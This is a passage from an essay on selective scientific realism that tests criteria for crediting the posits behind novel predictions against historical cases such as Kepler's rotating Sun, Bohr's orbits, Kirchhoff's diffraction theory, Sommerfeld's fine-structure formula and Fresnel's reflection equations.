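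He is right about use, but credit is a reason to believe a posit, and replacements affect how strong that reason is. In the earlier example, success raised the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.45. Suppose a rival H* also starts at 0.2 and also makes the prediction certain, that H and H* can't both be true, and that the prediction has a 0.3 chance if both are false. Success then raises the probability of H only to 0.34 (0.2/0.58). The no-miracles argument depends on success being very unlikely if H is false, and a good rival makes success more likely in that case.

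Lyons's complaint about the word "available" is harder to answer. If it means available when scientists made the prediction, a posit may lack a replacement only because scientists rarely look for substitutes for posits that are working. If it means available at any time, nobody can show that a posit meets the criterion. Lyons adds that Psillos never applies his criterion to the historical cases he discusses.

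Lyons would therefore drop the replacement test and credit everything that actually led scientists to a prediction, including mystical beliefs, weak analogies and arithmetic mistakes. Realists would then have to say that all of these were approximately true.

### Kepler's spinning Sun

In the *Astronomia Nova* (1609), Johannes Kepler predicted that the Sun spins, which nobody had yet observed. He said that it turns in the direction in which the planets travel, roughly in the plane of the Earth's orbit, and faster than any planet goes round it. In 1611 and 1612, Johannes Fabricius and Galileo watched sunspots move across the Sun and concluded that it rotates.

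Lyons traces the prediction to these posits:

1. The Sun is divine and sits at the centre of the world.
2. Planets move only when something pushes them.
3. The Sun pushes them round with rays that it sends out, which Kepler called the *anima motrix*, or moving soul.
4. The push gets weaker with distance.

Kepler reasoned that since the Sun's rays carry the planets round it, the rays must be rotating, and so must the Sun. He thought the planets go round more slowly than the Sun turns because they resist the push.

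None of this is even roughly right. A planet needs no push to keep moving, and the Sun pulls planets inward instead of sweeping them along. The planets orbit in the same direction as the Sun rotates because they all formed from one rotating cloud.

Lyons credits all four posits. Psillos's criterion excludes the divinity of the Sun, because the rays would have the same effect if the Sun were an ordinary lamp. It doesn't exclude the rays, because Kepler had no derivation without them and nobody in 1609 had another explanation. Kant, and later Laplace, suggested the rotating cloud only in the eighteenth century. So a badly false posit passes both of Psillos's tests for a phenomenon that nobody had yet observed.

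A realist could answer that the prediction was easier than it looks. All the known planets orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, and the inner ones take less time. Anyone who extended this pattern inward to the Sun would get the direction, plane and rough speed that Kepler predicted for its rotation without positing any rays, and would only have to guess that the Sun rotates.

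I find this only partly convincing. The Sun's axis is about 7 degrees from perpendicular to the plane of the Earth's orbit, and an axis pointing at random has less than a 1% chance of being that close. The prediction was easy only for someone who already expected the Sun to follow the planets.

How much one such case damages realism depends on what the realist claims. Lyons takes the realist to claim that the posits used in novel successes are approximately true, and a single false one refutes that. Psillos writes that successful theories are "typically" approximately true, which allows exceptions, though he doesn't say how many.

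Newton relied on Kepler's laws in working out his law of gravitation, so Lyons also gives Kepler's posits of a divine Sun and its rays some credit for the discovery of Neptune, a success of Newton's theory. He suspects that any criterion that denied them this credit would be "arbitrary and contrived".

### Posits outside the derivation

Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, proposes a criterion that doesn't seem arbitrary. He distinguishes between the posits from which a prediction follows and those that merely guided a scientist's thinking, and gives no credit to the latter.

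His example is the achromatic lens. A simple lens bends each colour by a different amount, so early telescopes showed coloured fringes round everything. People don't see such fringes with the naked eye. Some eighteenth-century lens makers concluded that the eye cancels them by passing light through two materials, its lens and the fluid around it. By the 1750s Chester Moor Hall and John Dollond had each copied the idea by combining a convex lens of one kind of glass with a weaker concave lens of another, and the fringes disappeared.

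The eye produces coloured fringes, and the brain removes them. Vickers argues that the lens makers never relied on the false claim that the eye avoids these fringes. They reasoned from how light behaves in two kinds of glass, and anybody who had copied the eye closely would have failed.

We could instead describe the success as the correct prediction that some combination of two lenses will remove the fringes. That prediction does follow from the false claim about the eye. Vickers replies that such a vague prediction deserves very little credit, because any of a great many designs would have made it true.

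On this view, Kepler's rays get no credit for the prediction of Neptune, because Le Verrier's calculation started from Newton's law and would be the same however Newton found that law. The derivation of the Sun's rotation does use the rays, though, so that case remains a problem for the view.

Vickers admits that it isn't always clear which posits a derivation used. Historians can often reconstruct a derivation in more than one way, and a posit may appear in only some of the versions. Scientists also leave premises unstated. If Kepler silently assumed that a divine body must move the bodies around it, his derivation used the Sun's divinity after all.

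### How impressive a success has to be

Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* (1950) used old myths and legends to reconstruct the recent history of the solar system. It claimed that Jupiter had thrown out Venus as a comet, and that Venus had then nearly collided with the Earth and later with Mars. Velikovsky argued that these near misses, and earlier passes close to the Sun, had heated Venus, so its surface must still be hot. Over the following decades, astronomers found that the surface is hot.

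Velikovsky's prediction that Venus would be hot was novel and correct, but he derived it from posits that are entirely false. Vickers concludes that a success must be impressive as well as novel. "Hot" was a vague prediction that would have come true at any temperature above about 50 °C.

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though. Vickers notes that most scientists in 1950 expected Venus to have a cold surface, because its clouds reflect so much sunlight. Suppose one of them gave "hot" a probability of 1 in 10 and Velikovsky's theory 1 in a million. The success would have made the theory ten times more probable, at about 1 in 100,000. It is therefore some evidence for the theory, but the theory was so improbable at the start that it is still not worth believing.

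Vickers judges how impressive a success is by how easily it could have come about by luck and how closely it matches measurements. The second criterion helps realists answer one of the newer cases in Lyons (2016), *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*. In 1801 Johann von Soldner predicted that light bends as it passes the Sun, because he thought light consists of particles that have weight. Light does bend there, but by about twice the amount he calculated.

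In another of Lyons's cases, the prediction matches the measurements far better. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild solved Einstein's equations for a perfectly round Sun that does not rotate, in a universe with nothing else in it. Physicists used his solution to predict the bending of light correctly. A realist can reasonably say that the false posits were close enough to the truth, because the Sun's slow spin barely affects the light. Lyons thinks realists mention such idealisations without seeing how badly they conflict with the claim that the posits used to make a successful prediction are approximately true.

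Kyle Stanford has objected that realists have no principled way to say how impressive a success must be before we should believe the theory. Vickers answers that they don't need a threshold, because belief comes in degrees and should be stronger when the success is more impressive. This seems right to me, but it concedes part of the original realist position. A realist is then anyone who thinks that at least some successes justify high confidence, and many antirealists could agree with that person about most of the history of science.

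### Can philosophers call an accepted claim idle?

Some critics doubt that philosophers have any standard for calling a claim idle when scientists accept it. The draft chapter *Small-r realism* (2026) argues that evidence from experience is the only support a scientific claim can have, so selective realists either get the evidence wrong, by disregarding the evidence for the parts of a theory they leave out, or add nothing to it. The chapter also finds no way to identify the indispensable parts of a theory when somebody first proposes it.

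The first of these complaints has a fairly simple answer. Calling a posit idle means that one particular success doesn't support it, though other evidence may. The claim that atoms move more vigorously in warm steel was idle in the rail calculation, but physicists have plenty of other evidence for it. Anyone who can follow a derivation can delete a premise and check whether the result still follows, so the verdict doesn't rest on a philosopher's authority.

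Psillos would leave the judgement to the scientists, but they can get it wrong. In 1823 Laplace used the new ratio and his caloric theory to calculate how much more heat compressed air should give off, and got 24.9%. Delaroche and Bérard had measured 24%, and Laplace took the agreement as good confirmation of his views, but the correct figure was 36%.

Even so, Poisson calculated the speed of sound in the same year without a theory of heat, while most of his colleagues still believed in caloric. Stanford says that realists who defend themselves by dividing up past theories win only Pyrrhic victories, partly because they use present science to decide which parts were working. But scientists could already see at the time that the speed of sound could be calculated without caloric.

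The engineer Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines is much harder to sort out, and *Small-r realism* calls it troublesome even in retrospect. In 1824 Carnot proved that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one, meaning an engine that can run backwards and return all the heat it used. He thought that heat fell from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, like water over a mill wheel, with none of it lost on the way. A more efficient engine could therefore drive a reversible one backwards, returning all the heat to the boiler with some work left over. That would be work from nothing, which is impossible.

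Carnot's conclusion is true, and engineers still use it. His proof did not need heat to be a fluid, the part of caloric theory that Psillos wants to call idle. But it did need all the heat that left the boiler to reach the condenser, which is false because an engine turns some of its heat into work. Rudolf Clausius published a proof without this assumption in 1850. Until then, Carnot's false posit passed the deletion test, and no replacement was available.

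## Cutting a false posit down to the part that was needed

Carnot's proof rested on a false premise, which Clausius replaced with the principle that heat never passes from a cold body to a hot one unless something else changes too. Selective realists hope that most repairs are simpler. A false posit may contain a weaker claim that is true and still gives the prediction, in which case only the weaker claim deserves credit.

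In a 2005 example from the philosopher Juha Saatsi, a crowded lift won't move. Someone who thinks the load is 50 kg over the limit will predict this correctly even if it is really 80 kg over, because the prediction needs only the claim that the load is too heavy. Vickers built a definition on this example. A posit contains any weaker claim that we can infer from it, and its working part is the weakest of these that still yields the prediction, given the other premises.

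This definition also clarifies the word "available" in Psillos's replacement test, which Lyons had found too vague. The available replacements for a posit are the weaker claims it contains. Scientists can look for those as soon as they have the posit, without waiting for a rival theory.

Probabilities give the same result for the lift example. Suppose the lift has a 0.4 chance of being overloaded and a 0.1 chance of being overloaded by 50 kg. An overloaded lift never moves, and other faults stop 30% of lifts that are not overloaded. When the lift fails to move, the probability that it is overloaded rises to 0.69, and the probability that it is overloaded by 50 kg rises to 0.17. The detailed claim becomes more probable only because it entails that the lift is overloaded. If the lift is overloaded, the probability that the excess is 50 kg is still one in four, so the failure does not support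 the detail itself.

### Bohr's orbits

In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus only on certain orbits, each with its own energy. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom emits light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by Planck's constant. Bohr's model correctly predicted the spectral lines of ionised helium, the exact colours that helium atoms emit after losing one of their two electrons. But electrons in atoms don't follow orbits or any other paths.

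Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* (PMI is short for "pessimistic meta-induction", another name for the pessimistic induction), argues that the orbits deserve no credit for this success. If the electron can have only certain orbits, it can have only certain energies, and the prediction can be calculated from the energies without using the orbits. In electronvolts, the usual unit at this scale, the energies are −13.6 × Z²/n², where Z is the charge of the nucleus (2 for helium) and n is a whole number. An electron that drops from n = 4 to n = 3 in ionised helium loses 54.4 × (1/9 − 1/16) = 2.64 electronvolts, which gives a blue line.

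But the claim that the electron has only certain energies doesn't tell us which ones, and Bohr worked out the values by treating the electron as an orbiting body. In 2000, the philosopher John Norton rebuilt the derivation without orbits, except in the domain where quantum theory has to agree with classical physics. That exception is fairly harmless because it concerns electrons that the nucleus holds only weakly, and a classical orbit is still a reasonable approximation for those. So cutting the orbits seems to work for Bohr's theory, although what remains is more than the claim that the electron has only certain energies.

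### How small the part can get

The smallest sufficient part of a claim can be too small to support predictions about other cases. Take the assistant's claim that steel lengthens by 12 millionths of its length per degree. It entails the much weaker claim that if this steel rail is 30 m long and warms by 45 degrees, it will lengthen by 16.2 mm. Together with the rail's length and the two temperatures, the weaker claim yields the prediction, so by the definition the user should credit only that. But then the user has no reason to expect any particular expansion in a 20 m rail, or in the same rail on a hotter day.

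Every posit used to derive a prediction can be weakened to the conditional "if the other premises are true, so is the prediction". Psillos excluded a similar trivial substitute from his replacement test as ad hoc, but this one is harder to exclude because the posit itself entails it. Any other claim that yields the prediction from the same premises must entail it too, so this conditional is always the smallest sufficient part of the posit. Peters (2014), in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, similarly warns that if we may accept an intermediate result and drop the assumptions behind it, we can continue until only the empirical results are left.

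Vickers noticed part of the problem. He considers only steps that combine several premises, because a lone premise could always be cut down to its conclusion, but the conditional shows that this restriction isn't enough. He also points out that any posit entails that things behave as if it were true, which is enough for the prediction. He suggests that the words "as if" add nothing scientifically, so the working part is simply the posit without them. He admits it is still unclear how much content is strictly necessary. Perhaps it is only the theory's Ramsey sentence, which says that some things stand in the relations the theory describes, without saying what those things are.

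Three years later he dealt with another troublesome kind of weaker claim. "The load is 50 kg too heavy" entails "the load is 50 kg too heavy or the motor has burnt out", which also implies that the lift won't move. To exclude such claims, Vickers requires that a posit lead to the conclusion *solely in virtue of* entailing the weaker claim. The person in the lift was thinking about weight, not motors, so the clause about the motor played no part in the reasoning. This requirement seems right, and it would also exclude the conditional about the rail. But it means that logic alone can't identify which part of a posit was needed. Somebody has to judge how the reasoning went, and Vickers doesn't offer a general account of how to do that.

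He also leaves one problem unsolved. Suppose I believe the load is 700 kg and the limit is 600 kg, and I conclude that the lift is overloaded. I could weaken the first belief to "the load is over 600 kg", or the second to "the limit is under 700 kg", and reach the same conclusion. But I can't weaken both, because a load of 610 kg and a limit of 690 kg would fit both weaker beliefs without the lift being overloaded. I can drop either exact figure if I keep the other, and the derivation doesn't settle which one to drop.

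### Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction

When light passes through a small hole it spreads out and forms a pattern of bright and dark fringes, an effect called diffraction. In 1882 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff derived a formula for the pattern. His derivation, which Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success*, brought into the realism debate, went roughly as follows:

1. A mathematical theorem gives the amplitude of the light, U, at any point. All it needs is the value of U, and how fast U changes in the direction perpendicular to the surface, everywhere on a closed surface around the point.
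2. Kirchhoff chose a surface made up of the hole, the dark side of the screen, and part of an enormous sphere.
3. He assumed that U and its rate of change are both zero just behind the screen, that both have the same values in the hole as if there were no screen, and that the distant sphere contributes nothing.
4. That leaves only the hole. The amplitude at the point is the sum of contributions from every part of the hole, and its square gives the brightness.

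The full formula for a point source of strength A is

U = −(iA/2λ) ∫ [e^(ik(r+s))/(rs)] × [cos(n,r) − cos(n,s)] dS

where λ is the wavelength, k is 2π/λ, r and s are the distances from a spot in the hole to the source and to the observer, and the cosines depend on the directions of those two lines. The exponential keeps track of whether waves from different spots arrive in step, and this is what produces the fringes.

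The formula is extremely accurate if the hole is several wavelengths wide and the source and observer are at least several wavelengths away, and people who work in optics still use it. But the assumptions in step 3 are false. Saatsi and Vickers quote a 1947 verdict that the theory's only virtue "lies in its correct predictions and not in its false assumptions".

Kirchhoff's assumptions contradict one another. Fixing U on the whole surface determines its rate of change, and vice versa, but Kirchhoff fixed both. Henri Poincaré pointed out by 1892 that if you use the formula to calculate the light in the hole, you don't get back the values Kirchhoff put in. Physics students still learn this, for instance from Michigan State University lecture notes, which cite a standard textbook both for the contradiction and for the fact that the usual diffraction calculations rest on Kirchhoff's approximation.

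Dropping either of Kirchhoff's two assumptions about the back of the screen removes the contradiction. This gives two consistent theories, both named after Lord Rayleigh and Arnold Sommerfeld. Except very close to the hole, Kirchhoff's formula is the average of the two theories' formulas. For light that arrives straight on and leaves at an angle of 10 degrees, the three amplitudes differ by less than 2%, so Kirchhoff didn't need both assumptions.

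But the two consistent theories still assume that whichever quantity they use has the same value in the hole as it would without the screen. Calculations from Maxwell's equations, which became possible only with modern computers, show that Kirchhoff's values there are badly wrong. Saatsi and Vickers concluded that a posit essential to a very impressive success was not even approximately true. They advised realists to give up what they called naive optimism, the view that true assumptions explain every significant novel success. They thought realism could survive if Kirchhoff's problem had peculiarities that most of science lacks.

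In his paper on convergent realism, Vickers took back the claim that the essential posit was false. Kirchhoff's assumed values contain a lot of information, and perhaps only some of it affected the diffraction pattern. The physicist G. Brooker seemed to have found the relevant part in 2008. He used Fourier analysis, which represents any pattern of light across a slit as a sum of ripples. Ripples finer than the wavelength fade very close to the slit, while coarser ones travel on as ordinary light. With light of 500 nanometres, for example, a ripple that repeats every 250 nanometres falls to about a fifty-thousandth of its strength within 500 nanometres of the slit. Brooker called the ripples that reach the distant diffraction pattern active and the others inactive. Errors in the inactive ripples don't affect that pattern.

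Vickers doubted that this helps the realist, because Kirchhoff never posited any ripples. If a car's weight is a third of some number K, we can write it as K/2 − K/4 + K/8 − K/16 and so on, but no part of the car has a negative weight. He thought that Brooker's components are a useful way to represent the light, and that Kirchhoff's posit doesn't entail that they exist.

This objection looks too strong by Vickers's own definition, on which a posit contains whatever we can infer from it. We can calculate the strength of each ripple from the light at every spot in the slit, just as we can calculate the average height of the people in a room from their individual heights, even if nobody is that tall. Kirchhoff's posit does entail a weaker claim about the light in the hole, roughly that it is the same as it would be without the screen once we smooth out all detail finer than a wavelength. This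 is a fair approximation for a hole many wavelengths wide.

The more serious worry is that this claim adds little to the prediction. Far from the slit, the light at an angle θ comes from a single ripple, the one that repeats every λ/sin θ. A claim about how strong the active ripples are is therefore very nearly a claim about the distant pattern. Brooker's division explains how Kirchhoff could be wrong about the slit and right about the pattern. But it saves the realist's claim by bringing it close to something an antirealist accepts anyway. Vickers didn't claim to have settled the matter, and left open whether a more careful analysis could find a true working part.

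### Sommerfeld's formula

Sommerfeld also gave realists what many of them regard as their hardest case. Bohr's model explained the main lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, but some of these lines turn out, on close inspection, to be groups of lines very near one another. This is the fine structure. In 1916 Sommerfeld explained it by letting the electron move on ellipses as well as circles and applying Einstein's special relativity. An electron on an ellipse speeds up as it approaches the nucleus, and on the view of the time its mass increases with its speed. This slightly changes the energy, by an amount that depends on the shape of the ellipse. Sommerfeld's formula for the energy is

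E = mc² / √(1 + α²Z² / (n − k + √(k² − α²Z²))²)

where m is the mass of the electron at rest, c is the speed of light, α is about 1/137 and Z is the charge of the nucleus. The whole number n gives the size of the orbit and k, which runs from 1 to n, its shape.

For n = 2 in hydrogen, the circular orbit (k = 2) and the elliptical orbit (k = 1) differ in energy by 0.000045 electronvolts, while removing the electron from either takes 3.4 electronvolts. The formula gives many such small differences, for hydrogen and for any other atom with only one electron left.

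Paul Dirac's 1928 relativistic quantum theory of the electron has no orbits, but it gives exactly Sommerfeld's formula. The quantum mechanics of 1925, which ignored relativity, could not produce this formula. In 1947 physicists found a small departure from it, caused by effects that neither Sommerfeld nor Dirac had included.

Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, concludes that the theory was successful enough that a realist at the time would have had to believe at least part of it, and it seems fair to hold realists to that. There were anomalies, since the formula gives the energies but not which jumps between them actually occur, and physicists tried six sets of rules for that between 1916 and 1926, none of which fitted all the measurements. But most physicists were not worried. In February 1925, with Bohr's and Sommerfeld's approach in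 trouble almost everywhere else, Werner Heisenberg still wrote that the hydrogen atom was "in good shape".

The cut that worked for Bohr doesn't work for Sommerfeld. He calculated his energies from an electron that moves along a path and changes speed on the way, and without the path there is nothing to put into the calculation. His theory does entail the weaker claim that the electron can have only the energies in the formula. That claim is true, or very nearly, but it is the result he was trying to derive.

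Physicists have mostly called the agreement luck. Ralph Kronig described it in 1960 as "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". Others say that two errors cancelled. Sommerfeld used classical orbits where he should have used waves, and he left out spin, the electron's built-in angular momentum, which nobody had yet proposed. According to Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam, these two errors happen to cancel exactly in hydrogen.

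If we treat the electron as a relativistic wave without spin, we get Sommerfeld's formula with his whole number k replaced by ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. This makes the gap at n = 2 nearly three times too large. Dirac's equation, which includes spin, replaces k with the electron's total angular momentum plus a half. That total is always a whole number plus a half, so the sum is a whole number again. Including spin therefore cancels the shift in k that comes from treating the electron as a wave.

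Vickers thinks it is misleading to speak of two errors, because that suggests independent mistakes, one of which removes an amount that the other had added. In Dirac's theory, spin comes with the relativistic wave equation, so we can't take it out to see what difference it makes. Sommerfeld said in the 1940s that his theory and Dirac's both depend on special relativity, which is true but doesn't explain why their results agree to the last decimal place.

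An explanation on which both omissions were irrelevant would suit realists better, but it looks hopeless because physicists regard spin as a cause of the fine structure. In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory* (2012), Vickers judged that explaining the success by true assumptions was "almost certainly impossible". By 2018 he had changed his mind, and argued that enough of the relevant structure carried over from Sommerfeld's theory to Dirac's. This defence gives up Sommerfeld's account of what the electron was doing and relies on relations that the two theories share. Nobody seems to have found a part of the content of Sommerfeld's posits that is true, yields the formula, and amounts to much more than the formula itself.

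Errors can cancel in a single derivation or in an AI model's reasoning. Badino (2016), in *How To Make Selective Realism More Selective (and More Realist Too)*, therefore wants a posit to succeed repeatedly, in varied problems and with methods that scientists have come to trust. His example is the slow turning of the Moon's elongated orbit. Newton's calculation gave only half the observed rate. Some astronomers proposed vortices or a resisting medium in space, but Leonhard Euler's equations became unmanageable when he tried to include the medium. In 1749 Alexis Clairaut obtained the missing half from the law of gravitation alone, by including smaller terms that everyone had left out.

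Sommerfeld's orbits do badly on this test. The wider theory failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and for the effect of magnetic fields on hydrogen's spectral lines. So anyone who required varied successes had reason to doubt the orbits before 1925, although the physicists who knew the evidence best mostly didn't doubt them for hydrogen.

### Choosing the needed parts in hindsight

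In all these cases, we judge which parts were true by present-day physics. We know that Bohr was right about energies and wrong about orbits because we have a later theory. In a 2006 passage that Peters quotes, Stanford objected that realists use the same present theory twice, first to decide which parts of a past theory were true and then to decide which parts made it successful. He calls a match between the two lists "virtually guaranteed".

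Peters replies that the parts a later theory keeps from an earlier one aren't quite guaranteed to explain the earlier theory's success. They wouldn't, for example, if all that survived of Kepler's theory of the Sun's rotation were the statement that the Sun is at the centre. He concedes, though, that explanations are far easier to construct after the event and that realists badly need a criterion they can apply beforehand.

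Stanford argued in 2003 that scientists themselves could not have supplied one, and he quoted three who got it wrong:

- Maxwell insisted at the end of his treatise on electricity and magnetism that energy travelling between bodies must be in some material medium on the way. Physicists later kept his equations and gave up the medium.
- The biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that cells of different kinds must contain different hereditary material, and called the conclusion "inevitable". In fact almost all the cells of a body carry the same genes and use different ones.
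- Lavoisier found it difficult to conceive of the effects of heat without a real, very subtle fluid that pushes the particles of bodies apart.

Each of them was a leading expert on the theory in question, and each believed that a part of it was indispensable when we now think it was not. Stanford concludes that the pessimistic induction returns in a new form, since scientists have often been wrong about which parts of their theories were needed, and we should expect to be wrong about ours.

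In these quotations, however, Maxwell, Weismann and Lavoisier were saying that they couldn't conceive of the phenomena in any other way. Whether a particular derivation used a claim is a different question, and often an easier one to answer. Vickers makes this point about Bohr, who may well have found it inconceivable that an electron could have a fixed energy without an orbit. Bohr could still have noticed that his calculation of the helium lines used only the energies. He would then have seen that the success supported the energies directly, and that he had inferred the orbits from them because he could imagine no alternative. Poisson similarly calculated the speed of sound without deciding what heat is.

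Cutting a false posit down to the part that was needed is a good answer to Stanford when somebody can write out the derivation without the doubtful claim. It doesn't help with Sommerfeld, because nobody in 1916 could have written that derivation, and it wouldn't have helped Kepler with his rays.

Vickers also proposed a recipe for finding working parts before a theory is replaced:

1. Choose an impressive novel prediction whose derivation is not in serious dispute.
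2. Start from the last step, and keep only the content of its premises that is needed to reach the prediction.
3. Go back one step, and keep only the content needed to reach what you have just kept.
4. Continue for as long as the steps are valid inferences.

Vickers admits that the recipe is unfinished, since "needed" raises all the difficulties about the smallest part. But he thinks it could at least identify some idle content. If Kirchhoff had checked his assumed values and found that some of their content didn't affect the pattern, he could have predicted that later physics would not keep that content. Vickers says the same of Bohr, whose redundant orbits did disappear.

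### Peters's criterion

Atomic theory is a counterexample to such forecasts. Peters points out that no single success of the theory uses everything we believe about atoms. To explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, chemists need units that combine in fixed proportions, whether or not those units bounce off one another. To explain Brownian motion, the jittering of pollen grains in water, physicists need small bodies that collide, whatever their chemistry. If we separately cut each derivation down to what it needs, we never credit the claim that the same atoms do both. By Vickers's reasoning, a careful chemist in 1850 might have wrongly forecast that science would drop this claim.

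Peters therefore asks what explains the successes of a whole group of claims, and his answer is the posits that unify them. A posit passes his test if it entails more confirmed results than scientists needed to arrive at it, so that "we get out more than we put in". He starts with the confirmed observations, adds any law that passes, then any higher-level posit that passes, and stops when nothing more qualifies.

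In Fresnel's theory of light, the laws for how much light a surface reflects pass the test, because they cover far more cases than anyone needed in order to construct them. So does the claim that light consists of transverse waves, which vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, since it ties those laws to the facts about polarised light. The ether fails, because its one additional consequence was that the measured speed of light should depend on how the observer is moving, and experiments did not find this. Peters accepts that if they had, realists who followed his criterion would have had to believe in the ether.

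This test answers Stanford's main demand, since a physicist in the 1830s could have applied it. It also prevents a posit from being cut down to the prediction itself. The expansion rate of steel passes because it covers every steel rail at every ordinary temperature, while the conditional about one rail on one day fails. Peters acknowledges two difficulties. He has no exact way to count how much a posit entails, and rewriting a theory's axioms can make an arbitrary claim look like a unifier. He replies, correctly, that every account of confirmation has the rewriting problem, but this doesn't solve it.

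Another difficulty comes from Sommerfeld, whom Peters doesn't discuss. Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits yielded the fine structure of hydrogen and ionised helium, and physicists also counted the theory's explanation of how electric fields split hydrogen's spectral lines as a great success. He seems to have got a good deal more out of the theory than he put in. The orbits unify these results much as transverse waves unify Fresnel's, so by Peters's criterion a physicist of 1920 should apparently have believed in them. The orbits' failure with ordinary helium doesn't obviously change this, because Peters builds up from confirmed results and gives no rule for subtracting failures. Peters says that a philosophical account, like a scientific theory, should risk being refuted, and this case seems to put his own at real risk.

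### Showing only what does not need belief

In his 2016 paper, Vickers argues that realists have made their task harder than necessary. They have tried to answer Laudan by saying which posits deserve belief, but he can be answered without doing that. An antirealist who offers a counterexample has to show that a success was impressive enough, that a fair reconstruction of the derivation uses a certain posit, that the success gives a reason to believe that posit, and that the posit is not even approximately true. The realist only has to rebut one of these claims. In Bohr's case, it is enough to show that the helium lines give no reason to believe in orbits, and the realist needn't say whether they support quantised energies or something weaker.

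This is a sound reply to counterexamples, and it avoids the problem of the shrinking part, because a realist can show that a posit says too much without finding exactly where to stop cutting. It also fits ordinary reasoning. When a lift doesn't move, we can be sure this doesn't show that the load is exactly 50 kg over the limit, even if we can't say exactly which weaker claim it supports.

This strategy doesn't answer Stanford's question. He wanted to know what we may believe about electrons or genes now, and the strategy only identifies things we needn't believe, though Vickers hopes that would at least narrow the possibilities. It also doesn't cover every counterexample. To show that Sommerfeld's orbits deserve no credit, the realist needs a weaker claim that could have replaced them in the derivation. Unless the structure that Sommerfeld's theory shares with Dirac's can do this, the only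 candidate is the formula itself.

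## Crediting the structure of a theory and not its objects

Structural realists would accept only Sommerfeld's formula, since they credit a theory's relations but not its account of what the related things are. John Worrall revived this position in 1989 because he accepted both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction. Both arguments can stand if Fresnel's equations were right and only his ether was wrong. Worrall called this "the best of both worlds". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), he described the continuity between Fresnel's theory of light and Maxwell's as one of "form or structure, not of content".

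Worrall traced the idea to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in the 1900s that Fresnel's aim had been to predict optical phenomena, and that his theory still did so after Maxwell. Poincaré thought that theories that picture the world in incompatible ways could express the same "true relations" between "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes".

Massimi (2010), in *Structural Realism*, doubts that Poincaré was a realist of Worrall's kind. Poincaré explained the agreement between Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories by two principles they share, the conservation of energy and the principle of least action, a rule about the path that light or a moving body takes. He regarded such principles as useful conventions that no experiment could confirm or refute. Massimi notes that Laplace's theory of light as particles also satisfied least action. A principle that rival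 theories share can't explain why one succeeded where the other failed, so Worrall does better to rely on Fresnel's equations, which are much more specific.

### Fresnel's ether and Maxwell's fields

The prediction of the bright spot came from Fresnel's 1818 theory of diffraction. To find the brightness at a point, he added up the waves arriving from every unblocked part of the wavefront, allowing for how far each had travelled. All points on the edge of a circular disc are equally far from the centre of its shadow, so the waves from around the edge arrive there in step. The calculation uses a wavelength and some distances, and doesn't depend on what is vibrating or in which direction. Fresnel had not yet concluded that the vibrations were at right angles to the ray.

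Fresnel's 1823 equations for reflected and transmitted light seem to rely on the ether much more. He pictured the ether as an elastic solid and light as a sideways vibration travelling through it. He took the ether to be equally stiff everywhere but denser inside glass, which slows the waves down. Light travels 1.5 times slower in glass of refractive index 1.5, so the ether there had to be 1.5² = 2.25 times as dense.

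Suppose light strikes this glass head on. Let the incoming vibration have size 1, the reflected one size r and the transmitted one size t. Fresnel needed two conditions:

- The ether just outside the surface moves with the ether just inside, so 1 + r = t.
- No energy disappears. The energy a wave delivers each second is proportional to density × speed × the square of the vibration. In glass, density × speed is 2.25/1.5 = 1.5 times its value in air, so 1 − r² = 1.5t².

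Dividing the energy equation by the other gives 1 − r = 1.5t, so r = −0.2 and t = 0.8. Brightness is proportional to the square of the vibration's amplitude, so the glass reflects 0.2² = 4% of the light. The other 96% (1.5 × 0.8²) enters the glass. The minus sign means that the reflected vibration is reversed.

In Maxwell's theory, light consists of an electric and a magnetic field that vibrate together. The electric field has the same strength on both sides of the surface, so again 1 + r = t. The magnetic field also matches across the surface. Inside the glass, it is 1.5 times as strong as the electric field in suitable units, and in the reflected wave its direction relative to the electric field is reversed, so 1 − r = 1.5t. Fresnel solved these same equations, so the answer is again 4%.

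| In the calculation | Fresnel | Maxwell |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity that vibrates | Sideways speed of the ether | Electric field |
| The quantity that is 2.25 times greater in glass | Density of the ether | Permittivity (how strongly a material responds to an electric field) |
| The quantity that is the same in air and glass | Stiffness of the ether | Magnetic permeability (the magnetic counterpart) |
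| Light reflected | 4% | 4% |

The two theories also agree at other angles. If the light arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues in the glass at an angle j, the size of the reflected vibration, as a fraction of the incoming one, is sin(i − j)/sin(i + j) when the vibration is parallel to the surface, and tan(i − j)/tan(i + j) when it is at right angles to that direction. At 56.3 degrees the glass reflects about 15% of the first kind of light and none of the second. Hendrik Lorentz derived both equations from Maxwell's theory in 1875.

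Fresnel also made a novel prediction by following his equations where his picture of the ether gave no guidance. When light inside glass hits the surface at a slant and none of it escapes, his equations contain square roots of negative numbers. He guessed that these represented a shift in the timing of the wave. He calculated that two such reflections, at 54°37′ in glass of index 1.51, would delay one of the light's two perpendicular vibrations by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other. He had a block of glass cut at that angle, and it produced the delay he had calculated.

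Fresnel's derivation relied less on the elastic solid ether than it seems to. He required the ether on both sides of the boundary to move together only along the surface, whereas two ordinary solids that stick together move together in every direction. In the 1830s the mathematician George Green worked out how waves would behave at the boundary between two such solids, and he recovered Fresnel's sine equation but only an approximation of the tangent equation. Fresnel therefore got the right equations partly by not treating the ether fully as an elastic solid, which supports Worrall's view that the ether doesn't deserve the credit.

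Maxwell kept the ether, as did most of his followers until after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Physicists kept Fresnel's equations when they replaced the elastic-solid ether with one that carried electric and magnetic fields, and again when they dropped the ether. In quantum theory, the 4% of light that the glass reflects becomes the chance that it reflects any one photon.

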